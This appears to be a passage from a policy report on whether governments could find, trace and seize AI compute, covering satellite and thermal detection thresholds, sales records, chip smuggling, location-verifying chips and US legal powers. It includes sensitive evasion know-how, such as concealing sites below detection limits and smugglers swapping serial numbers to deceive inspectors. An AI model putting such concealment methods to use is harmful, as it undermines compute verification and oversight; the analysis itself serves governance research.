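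In both cases, the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, since even the buildings of a very large one may look too generic. Epoch AI's finds in Ohio and Mississippi are evidence against this, but its analysts were searching a business park and a county rather than a whole country. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) starts from vendor records and uses images to check the buildings' location, size and identity and to fill in missing details. According to the paper, some new facilities may not appear in the available images yet. A government could pay for new images of its entire territory, but it would need software to search them, and the Federation considers automatic detection mostly conceptual so far.

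### Heat

An ordinary photograph shows that a site has cooling equipment, but a thermal image can also show whether it is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes how chillers and substations warm up when a data center starts operating, and a satellite can record this at a resolution of 3.5 meters. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports on a drone flight over a 50 MW unit in Vineland whose reported start date was October 2025. The cooling equipment on the roof was all in place but cold, so the unit was not operating yet. Both companies sell monitoring services, so their claims need independent confirmation. For example, SatVu advertises monitoring regardless of weather, although thermal cameras cannot see through thick cloud.

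Thermal images would help a consolidator tell working data centers from empty shells, and they could expose a large site without visible fans, because its heat still has to leave the building. But they do not show what the computers are doing. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. They are also of little help with small sites, because a typical chiller covers only a few pixels at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and a busy hotel's chiller is warm too.

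### Four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the visible signs disappear as a facility gets smaller. They start with sites that nobody is trying to hide and assume that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 MW.

**100,000 H100-equivalents (100 MW).** This is the planned size of the Ajman data center and somewhat less than the size of one building at Abilene. A site this large needs around a hundred air-cooled chillers that each remove about 1 MW of heat, or about four cooling towers as large as Google's in Omaha. Hardly any ordinary building has so much cooling equipment. The most similar sites are other large data centers, cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry such as smelters and chip factories. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A government could investigate every such site within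 its borders.

**10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW).** The building can be as small as 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. It typically has a row of tall cooling towers on the ground or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a row of towers next to such a small building an anomaly. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the country has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so that 3% is well over 100,000 buildings. Many ordinary buildings have a small tower on the roof, so analysts would have to go by the towers' size and position. Far fewer buildings are data centers of this class. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW, which was probably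 an undercount.

**1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW).** Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and one to three are enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same boxes. Nearly 180,000 US commercial buildings, about 3% of the total, have central chillers. Nobody has counted the data centers above 1 MW, but Pilz and Heim's estimates for other sizes imply that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide.

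**A facility with 100 H100-equivalents** draws 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-meter container. Its outdoor cooling units look like those of any other building. About 43% of US commercial buildings, or 2.5 million, have air conditioning of this type. Some proposed rules would cover even smaller clusters, such as the draft treaty that would monitor clusters of 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers and draw about 20 kilowatts.

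Koopmanschap and Barten rate how well each method works at these sizes:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | works | works | fails | fails |
| Aerial images | works | works | works partly | fails |
| Electricity records | works | works partly | works partly | fails |

Aircraft do slightly better than satellites because they can take sharper pictures and photograph buildings at an angle. But their pictures still show only the outside, and the extra detail doesn't help identify a facility if its chillers look like those on any other building.

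These ratings cover searches from a distance. A government that controls the territory can also send inspectors into suspicious buildings, which is practical for a few hundred candidates but hardly for 180,000. With that many, it would first have to shorten the list using other evidence, such as sales records, company registries and tips from informants.

### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW limit comes from the *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a project by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that tests whether satellite images can distinguish data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. There were only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of them was a small university cluster.

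This test is better evidence that smaller data centers are harder to detect than it is for a specific size limit. None of the data centers was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. The classifier missed all four of the smallest sites, but with a sample that small, it could still be able to detect about half of such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many data centers above 10 MW Clymer tested, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were 20, the classifier could still miss up to about 14% of large sites, at 95% confidence, compared with up to 3% if there were 100. The test sites were also already known, and known data centers may be easier to recognize than unknown ones.

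A search of a whole country would depend just as much on the false alarm rate, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of America's commercial buildings, investigators would have almost 60,000 buildings to check, far more than the number of large data centers. They could discard most of these by looking at the images themselves, but this would take many analysts.

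Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number depends on this one analysis. They point out that it shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

### Electricity records

A data center draws a lot of power at an almost constant rate, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities could identify customers with this pattern, but these would include cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, which also run around the clock. A 10 MW data center stands out from most customers but not from these. A 1 MW data center uses power much like a large hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. A 100 kW data center is one of millions of mid-size commercial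 customers.

The pattern of power consumption is even less informative about what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify the work from power consumption alone if the operator wants to deceive the inspectors. They expect better results if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can learn how each kind of work affects power consumption. A consolidator would need this information if it wanted to spare hospitals' and banks' computers, but not if it intended to seize every large data center.

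Electricity records also cover only power supplied by a utility, and an owner can generate its own. This is becoming normal in the United States, where AI companies are building gas plants at their data centers because the grid cannot supply them fast enough. On-site generation often creates another clue, though, because turbines stand outdoors, where a plane or satellite can photograph them, as happened in Memphis.

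Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images because a building that looks ordinary may still use far too much electricity. They call the two kinds of evidence independent. That holds for concealment, since disguising the cooling equipment doesn't change the power records, but less so for false alarms. Buildings that use a lot of electricity usually need a lot of cooling, so many of the hospitals and factories that look suspicious in images will also look suspicious in the records. The combination works best when an analyst compares a building's consumption with its apparent purpose, because a 10 MW draw is unremarkable for a chemical plant but not for a small warehouse.

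### Hidden sites

All these limits get worse if the owner conceals the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites, aircraft and electricity records would then work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fail at 10,000. An owner could supply its own power, build underground or make the site resemble other industry. Each measure adds cost and delay, and a large site needs many workers who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000. They have no data on this and describe their range as very uncertain. No public study has tested any detection method on deliberately concealed sites.

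Other kinds of intelligence could help, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a facility must be to escape them. Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from even an underground facility. But they must be close to it, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are almost no use for searching a country. Monitoring internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center.

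Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate an upper limit from the number of chips. Of the 20.2 million accelerators in their data, 4.5 million lack a known corporate owner, and 1.1 million of those are in the Chinese share. They expect that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving about a million chips for the largest possible hidden cluster. This limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million chips could fill a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Chips with known owners could also be hidden, so the true limit might be higher. For example, a state could order a well-known company to put some of its chips in a secret facility.

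A private owner hiding 10,000 H100s from their own government needs 10 MW of power, expensive equipment and the silence of everyone involved. A foreign state can provide all three, and it can also keep out foreign aircraft and forbid its utilities to cooperate with outside investigators. Hidden sites of this size are therefore mainly a concern when states try to check on each other.

### The catalog's coverage

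Koopmanschap and Barten write that the catalog covers 15% of the world's AI chips, but that figure originally referred to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. That is about 17%, which Epoch AI rounded to about 15%. The share of chips may have been different, because the newest data centers have faster chips than average.

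The figure is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates 46% for December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage tripled mainly because Epoch AI added dozens of sites, including many outside the United States. A small part of the increase may be because the later estimate uses only chips in operation, while the first included chips that companies had received but perhaps not installed.

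Neither percentage measures how much compute a government could find. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that buys commercial satellite images and reads public permits. It starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so much of the missing compute may be in ordinary data centers it has not looked for yet. The catalog is also weak evidence that a government could find hidden sites, because companies had already announced many of the listed sites, and journalists or local officials had written about others. Epoch AI mostly used the satellite images to confirm and measure what was already public.

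### More compute in the same building

The smallest site that satellite images can reveal depends on power and cooling, but a consolidator cares about computing capacity, and newer chips do more work per watt. With a PUE of 1.4 and Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment, a 10 MW site can run about 4,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 8,500 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore too high for a site with H100s, but roughly right for one with recent chips.

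Newer chips also produce more heat in less space, which could make a data center more conspicuous for its size. Epoch AI therefore expects buildings without visible cooling, such as Amazon's standard design, to become less practical. But an owner who wants to stay below 10 MW can install fewer chips. If satellites can't detect sites smaller than 10 MW, each more efficient generation of chips increases the compute that a single undetected building can hold.

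## Can chips be traced through records and through the chips themselves?

A government that can demand sales records could find most AI accelerators without having to spot them from outside a building, which may be impossible. Nearly all accelerators come from a few designers, and many reach the buyer through a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Each sale leaves invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers. These records are least reliable for buyers who wanted to hide their purchase, and records for gaming cards often don't go beyond the retailer.

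### From the seller to the server room

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe in detail how such a search could work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare them, and authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. If a company bought 400 H100s and declared 200, inspectors would visit it, and the server racks and cooling equipment would leave them little doubt about what the building is for.

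This comparison fails if the owner declares nothing and bought the chips through a middleman. Investigators then have to find people who know about the chips, such as the technicians who installed the cooling. The plan includes interviews, protection for informants, sting operations against illegal dealers, and surveillance of repair shops and the black market. Governments would also pay people to hand in chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair in secret.

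Scher and colleagues used their own judgment to rate methods of finding chips. They consider sales records very useful in a domestic search for clusters as small as about 1,000 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For those, they put more trust in stings, payments and black-market surveillance. They consider informants only somewhat useful to a government searching its own country, but very useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other sources.

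*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing data center chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and export rules already require them to keep records. They do not expect perfect coverage, since a government could press companies to falsify their records.

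Inspectors would then make random checks that the registered owners still have their chips. If 1,000 chips are missing and inspectors check one in a thousand registered chips, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If they check one in a hundred, the chance is above 99.9%. Aarne and Petrie use this calculation for chips sabotaged at the factory, but it applies equally to missing ones. A fairly small number of inspections can therefore reveal that chips are missing, but not where they went.

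### Owners and addresses

In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, have a known owner. This count is an estimate, since nobody tracked the chips from factory to buyer. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI relies mainly on financial analysts' estimates of each large customer's share of sales. It adjusts these shares to fit the companies' investment spending, then adds 3% to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they probably pay less per chip.

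The 15.7 million "chips" are probably H100-equivalents belonging to seven companies. The five American hyperscalers have 71% of the 20.2 million, or 14.3 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000) and for xAI (about 550,000) gives 15.7 million. An Epoch AI correction from April 2026 also suggests that the unit is H100-equivalents, because it equates 1 million of them with about 5% of the total. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips.

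Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. CoreWeave, for example, reported 850 megawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concluded from this that the company had installed about 497,000 GPUs, but the calculation does not show which buildings the GPUs are in. xAI is an exception because Epoch AI estimated its holdings from its two known sites near Memphis.

A government with authority over the seven companies could order them to list their chips by address. The companies presumably have such lists already, since they have to maintain the equipment, so the main risk is that they lie. Smaller owners are harder to check. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The import records showed who owned the other 50,000 or so, but not where they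 were. Those chips may have gone to China, though nobody has proved this.

### A registration schedule

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are easiest to find and could complete a forbidden training run fastest. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. The table shows when owners would have to register clusters above each size and how many days a cluster of exactly that size would need to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak 8-bit speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The last two columns repeat the calculation with the 30% utilization that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

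| H100-equivalents | Registered by | Days at 50% of 8-bit peak | Days at 30% of 8-bit peak | Days at 30% of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 | 19 | 39 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 | 195 | 390 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 | 1,218 | 2,436 |
| 1 | Never | 11,691 | 19,485 | 38,970 |

The last column is probably closest to practice. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of work. If the training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the chips ran at about 30% of their 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit. At that speed, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to reach the limit, compared with two years at peak speed.

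Under the original assumption, the smallest clusters covered by each deadline after day 1 could finish a forbidden run at about the time of that deadline, and larger ones could finish sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, for example, has until day 10 to register but could reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.3 days, or in 4.3 days at the slowest speed in the table. Even at that speed, a cluster of more than about 390 chips could finish before the day 100 deadline, and one of more than 53 chips could finish before the end of year 2.

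Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, so that the long search for them is finished by then. The draft is inconsistent about when owners must register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Its main text requires registration within 120 days, while an appendix allows two years.

Nobody has tried to carry out the proposed schedule. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could register most chips quickly, even if most clusters take longer. They base this on a curve fitted to Pilz and colleagues' AI supercomputer data, which excludes small clusters. This is plausible, given how much compute the hyperscalers own, but it gives little information about how many small clusters there are or how hard they would be to find.

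The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues expect a lower limit to be even harder to enforce, since they think clusters below 100 H100-equivalents may already be quite difficult to find.

But the draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 73 days on the original assumption, or in about eight months at the slowest speed. An owner who never had to register could therefore break this rule within a year.

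The limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the capability it allows from rising, the limit would have to drop from 16 to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, when the last clusters are due to register. Their draft treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods.

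### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls provide the best evidence of how well existing records work, because they gave many buyers a strong reason to hide their purchases. Smugglers probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and almost as much computing power as the middle estimate for all the world's gaming cards on jobs that fit on one card.

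Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To account for undiscovered cases, it assumed that authorities and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, most likely about a quarter. This assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on evidence about chips. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each.

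The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, but they are not fully independent because both use press reports and some of the same cases. The dealer estimate also follows the method of an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), so their broad agreement is weak confirmation. The CNAS study estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024.

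Records can mislead, as the largest case shows. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of selling Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent at least half of them on to China. Supermicro's records listed the front company as the buyer but didn't show who would use the servers. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, so a thorough check of its facilities might have exposed the scheme. Records are more useful after a smuggler is caught, because they can reveal earlier deals, though the chips will already be gone.

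Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that smugglers with advance notice of inspections had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other servers. In another case, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the site, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Inspectors would be harder to deceive if they arrived unannounced, especially if the chip itself could prove its identity, so that they didn't have to rely on a sticker on the case.

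Confiscating chips would be easier than stopping smuggling in some respects. A government searching its own territory can raid warehouses and arrest dealers, whereas American investigators get little help in China, where selling these chips is legal. Most existing chips also went to companies that bought them openly and cannot erase the seller's records. But if a seizure seemed likely, far more owners would have a reason to hide chips, and new buyers might use false names from the start. If 3% of the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 escaped seizure, 930,000 would remain, enough for 9,300 clusters of 100 each.

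### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove its location. In the most common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

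This method can show that a chip is in the right country, but not which building it is in. It fails if the owner extracts the key or disconnects the chip. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, Nvidia announced technology of its own in December 2025 that could meet some requirements of a proposed American law.

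Chips already in use are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues note that current chips lack tracking firmware and owners could refuse to install it. Governments could bundle the firmware with important security updates, but a capable state could probably still defeat it. They cite an estimate that hardware able to withstand such a state would take two to five years to develop. They think older chips could be retrofitted within one to two years, but only if the authorities know where those chips are.

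Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger option, in which chips need regularly renewed licenses to keep working. Authorities could stop renewing the license of any chip that is not at its registered location. A consolidator that only wants to deny others the use of chips would then have much less need to search for them, because hidden chips would stop working. This works only for chips that have the feature and whose owners cannot disable it.

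The proposed Chip Security Act is narrower. The Senate version would require location checks on advanced chips for export within 180 days and require companies to report any chips that end up in the wrong place, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's annual defense bill would probably include the act, although that bill's fate was still uncertain. The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes the act and calls the technology unproven.

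Even if Congress passes it, the act would be of limited use for a seizure. It concerns exports, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It also may not require checks by the chips themselves. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept on-site audits, or statements by American owners that all their chips are accounted for. The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*.

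### Records of gaming cards

Export controls also cover Nvidia's most powerful gaming card, the RTX 5090. It still reaches China, where dealers advertise it openly on social media alongside H100s, according to the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

Within a country, retail records would be a reasonable starting point. Online shops have delivery addresses, and some buyers register their graphics card for the warranty. But a cash sale may leave no name, and the record of a prebuilt PC may not mention the card inside. Even perfect sales records would only show who first bought each card, and many owners later sell theirs privately. Cryptocurrency miners, for example, sold large numbers of used cards after Ethereum ended mining in 2022.

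Software data would be more up to date. Windows, Nvidia's driver software and Steam can all identify the card in a PC, and whenever the PC connects to their servers, the companies see its internet address. A government could demand whatever data they keep and ask internet providers which households the addresses belong to. This might find a large share of ordinary gamers, who have no reason to hide. An owner who expects a search could take the PC offline, use a virtual private network or put the card in a drawer. If 200 million cards are in use and the government misses 1%, 2 million would be unaccounted for. At 6% of an H100's speed each, they would together have the nominal speed of 120,000 H100s.

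Someone would then have to collect the cards. Past attempts to collect other dispersed equipment give some idea of how many owners would comply.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, even though the best ones are not much weaker than data center chips and may offer more computing power for the money. A state or large company that used them in bulk would need a data center, which inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably notice. Authorities could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Purchases become more obvious as one buyer collects more cards. For example, 2 million cards would be about 6% of the desktop cards shipped worldwide in 2024.

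Small groups could still use gaming cards to run or modify models. Aarne and Petrie consider this tolerable because such groups would probably not have the weights of powerful models. If small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous, recalling the cards already in people's homes would probably be impractical. They conclude that restricting new cards would not be worthwhile either, because malicious actors could use the old ones. Governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies instead.

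Open-weight models are the biggest problem for this argument. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, small groups no longer need to steal them, and the exemption lets those groups keep the hardware to run it. More efficient training methods are another problem. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued at the present rate. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor these computers, and consider doing so morally undesirable. Aarne and Petrie reply that whoever has the most compute also benefits from this progress and can use it to build defenses. But that does little to help everyone else if a consolidator has destroyed the large data centers or uses them only for its own benefit.

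They also say that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. If they are wrong, dispersed cards could matter even if no one stockpiles them.

Their argument against restricting new cards is weaker than their argument against a recall. If gaming cards last about six years on average, as AI Impacts assumed for graphics chips, much of the stock would wear out within a decade of a ban on new unrestricted cards, and nobody would have to collect cards from homes. The remaining cards would also fall further behind new accelerators. A ban would be too slow for a consolidator that wants results within months, but it could work for a coalition that plans to stay in control for decades.

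Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful models and accept that some compute will remain outside the system. Millions of gaming cards are hard to trace, which may not matter much for that goal but would matter to a consolidator that wants to leave nobody else with useful compute.

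## Can a large data center be taken over and kept running?

A government can probably take over a large data center on its own territory and keep it running if the owner's staff cooperate. If they refuse, the government may be unable to use the chips for weeks, even though they still work. Shutting the data center down is much easier and needs nobody's cooperation. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon's sites there were still offline in September.

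### Ordering, occupying and disabling

A government can leave a data center's owner in charge of the machines and order it to run programs for whomever the government chooses. The government needs a legal power to do this, officials who know what to ask for, and penalties severe enough that executives comply. The company keeps providing the technicians, electricity, spare parts and passwords, so the government doesn't need its own. But the company can sue, work slowly, or claim that a job is technically impossible, and few officials could tell whether the claim is true. A foreign state cannot cancel the order, but it can stop supplying parts or retaliate against the company's business within that state's borders.

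Occupation means that police or soldiers control the building. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the usual protection as guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Any government can overcome these on its own territory. Keeping the data center running is harder, because the occupier has to provide whatever the owner withholds. An owner who sees the raid coming can delete encryption keys remotely, copy its models to another country and tell its engineers to stay away. If the site is abroad, the host government can cut its power and fiber cables or send troops.

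A government can disable a data center just by cutting off something the site can't run without. At home, it can order the utility to shut off the electricity, or the gas if the site has its own turbines, though backup generators may keep the chips running for a day or two. Abroad, it can try a cyberattack, sabotage or a missile strike. The owner can repair the damage or move its customers' work elsewhere, and the host state can add air defenses or strike back.

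Denying others the use of a data center is easier than capturing it in working order. Suppose a consolidator needs six things (the building, power, cooling, network, software and skilled staff) and has an independent 90% chance of securing each. Its chance of securing all six is 0.9^6, or about 53%. To deny the site to others, it only has to knock out one. This calculation is rough because the chances are not independent in reality. A cooperative owner supplies all six, while a hostile one may withhold several. A consolidator that wants to use the compute should therefore prefer ordering the owner to cooperate over raiding the site.

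### Running a site without its owner

Large clusters need constant repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly three quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. An operator therefore needs a stock of spare GPUs, cables and network parts. A foreign state that makes them could refuse to sell more. The occupier could repair some of the seized servers with parts from others, but the cluster would slowly shrink.

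An occupier without the passwords would lose time and data. Owners usually encrypt their drives, so if they delete the keys, the occupier can't recover the model weights and training data stored there. The chips would still work. Technicians with physical access can usually wipe an ordinary server and install new software, and many engineers outside the largest cloud companies know how to run Nvidia chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would be harder to restart, because most of the people who know how to run them in large numbers work for those two companies or their biggest customers.

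A government that seizes a large data center may also fail to capture the people who can run it. The site may have only one or two hundred permanent staff, who mainly look after the equipment. The engineers who control the software and assign jobs to the chips often work in another city or country. A government can threaten these engineers with prison if they are within its reach, but it would have trouble telling deliberately bad work from the ordinary faults of a large cluster.

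### Rented compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a government can take it from them without their cooperation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Orders to these six companies would therefore cover most of both developers' compute.

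Some of this compute is easy to identify. Amazon's Indiana campus, part of Project Rainier, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user and counts the chips as 470,000 H100-equivalents, probably more than a third of Anthropic's capacity at the time. A government that wanted to stop Anthropic's training could order Amazon to suspend Anthropic's access to that campus without sending anyone into the building.

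A consolidator that also wants to use the developers' models needs more than the chips. The developer controls the training code and most of the expertise, and it may hold the keys to its weights. But the cloud companies already run some of these models for their own customers, on computers that the developer may not control. Epoch AI estimates that such services made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may have added as much as 25% to OpenAI's own capacity. A government that ordered the cloud companies to keep these services running for its own use could have working models from the first day, but it might not be able to retrain them.

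A developer that loses rented servers in one country can rent others abroad, provided it has copied its weights in time and someone has enough spare chips. It could also sue its cloud provider for breach of contract. In the United States the suit would probably fail, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for complying with orders issued under it.

### American law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely basis for an order to a cloud company. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers', which is routine in defense procurement. He can also force a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defense. The government used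 the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

Much of Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government can demand a product that the company does not already make. That question is a serious obstacle to an order to retrain a model, but a smaller one to an order for compute. Cloud companies already rent out servers, so an order to serve the government first would be close to the law's routine use. An order to shut out every other customer would rely on the untested allocation power, though the word "facilities" in the law helps the government's case.

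The act no longer allows the president to requisition a data center outright. Title II originally granted that power, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the remaining powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends them from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the spending bill became law in early September. A separate bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

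In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to let the military use its Claude models without its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the threat might work even if the government's legal case was weak, because the threat only had to be credible. But according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped it by the deadline three days later, and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. The courts therefore never ruled on using the act against an AI company. When Trump invoked the act for oil production in October, he used a part that offers companies money, The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports.

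The president also has emergency powers over communication networks. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he* quotes section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" or place it under government control. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the conditions include a war or threat of war and compensation for government use. Congress wrote the law for telephones and telegraphs, and an owner could argue that a computing cluster is not a communication facility. The government could still close the fiber lines that connect the cluster, which would be enough to deny its use. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the risk that a president could also use the section's rules on priority for defense communications to slow down data centers.

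The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. At Jensen Huang's average of $25,000 per Hopper chip, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion new, without the building. The United States has roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if used chips are worth only $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which is a guess, compensation for all of them would exceed $220 billion. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the government could not avoid paying by calling the seizure a tax. It makes this argument against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a "one-time 50 percent tax" on AI companies, because one of the proposal's main aims is government control. But the duty to pay doesn't prevent a seizure, and courts can take years to settle the amount.

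*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the main precedent against a president who acts alone. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts how President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 and the owners sued and won. Truman wanted to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government, so the owners' staff kept them running. A judge ruled against the seizure after three weeks, but higher courts let the government keep the mills until June 2, when the Supreme Court decided that Truman had needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

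That ruling would not stop Congress from authorizing the seizure of data centers. It also came almost eight weeks after Truman's order, long enough for the 100 MW data center described earlier to repeat GPT-4's training about seven times. Rozenshtein points out that courts can sometimes block an order within days, and a company would have to win that early for the ruling to matter much.

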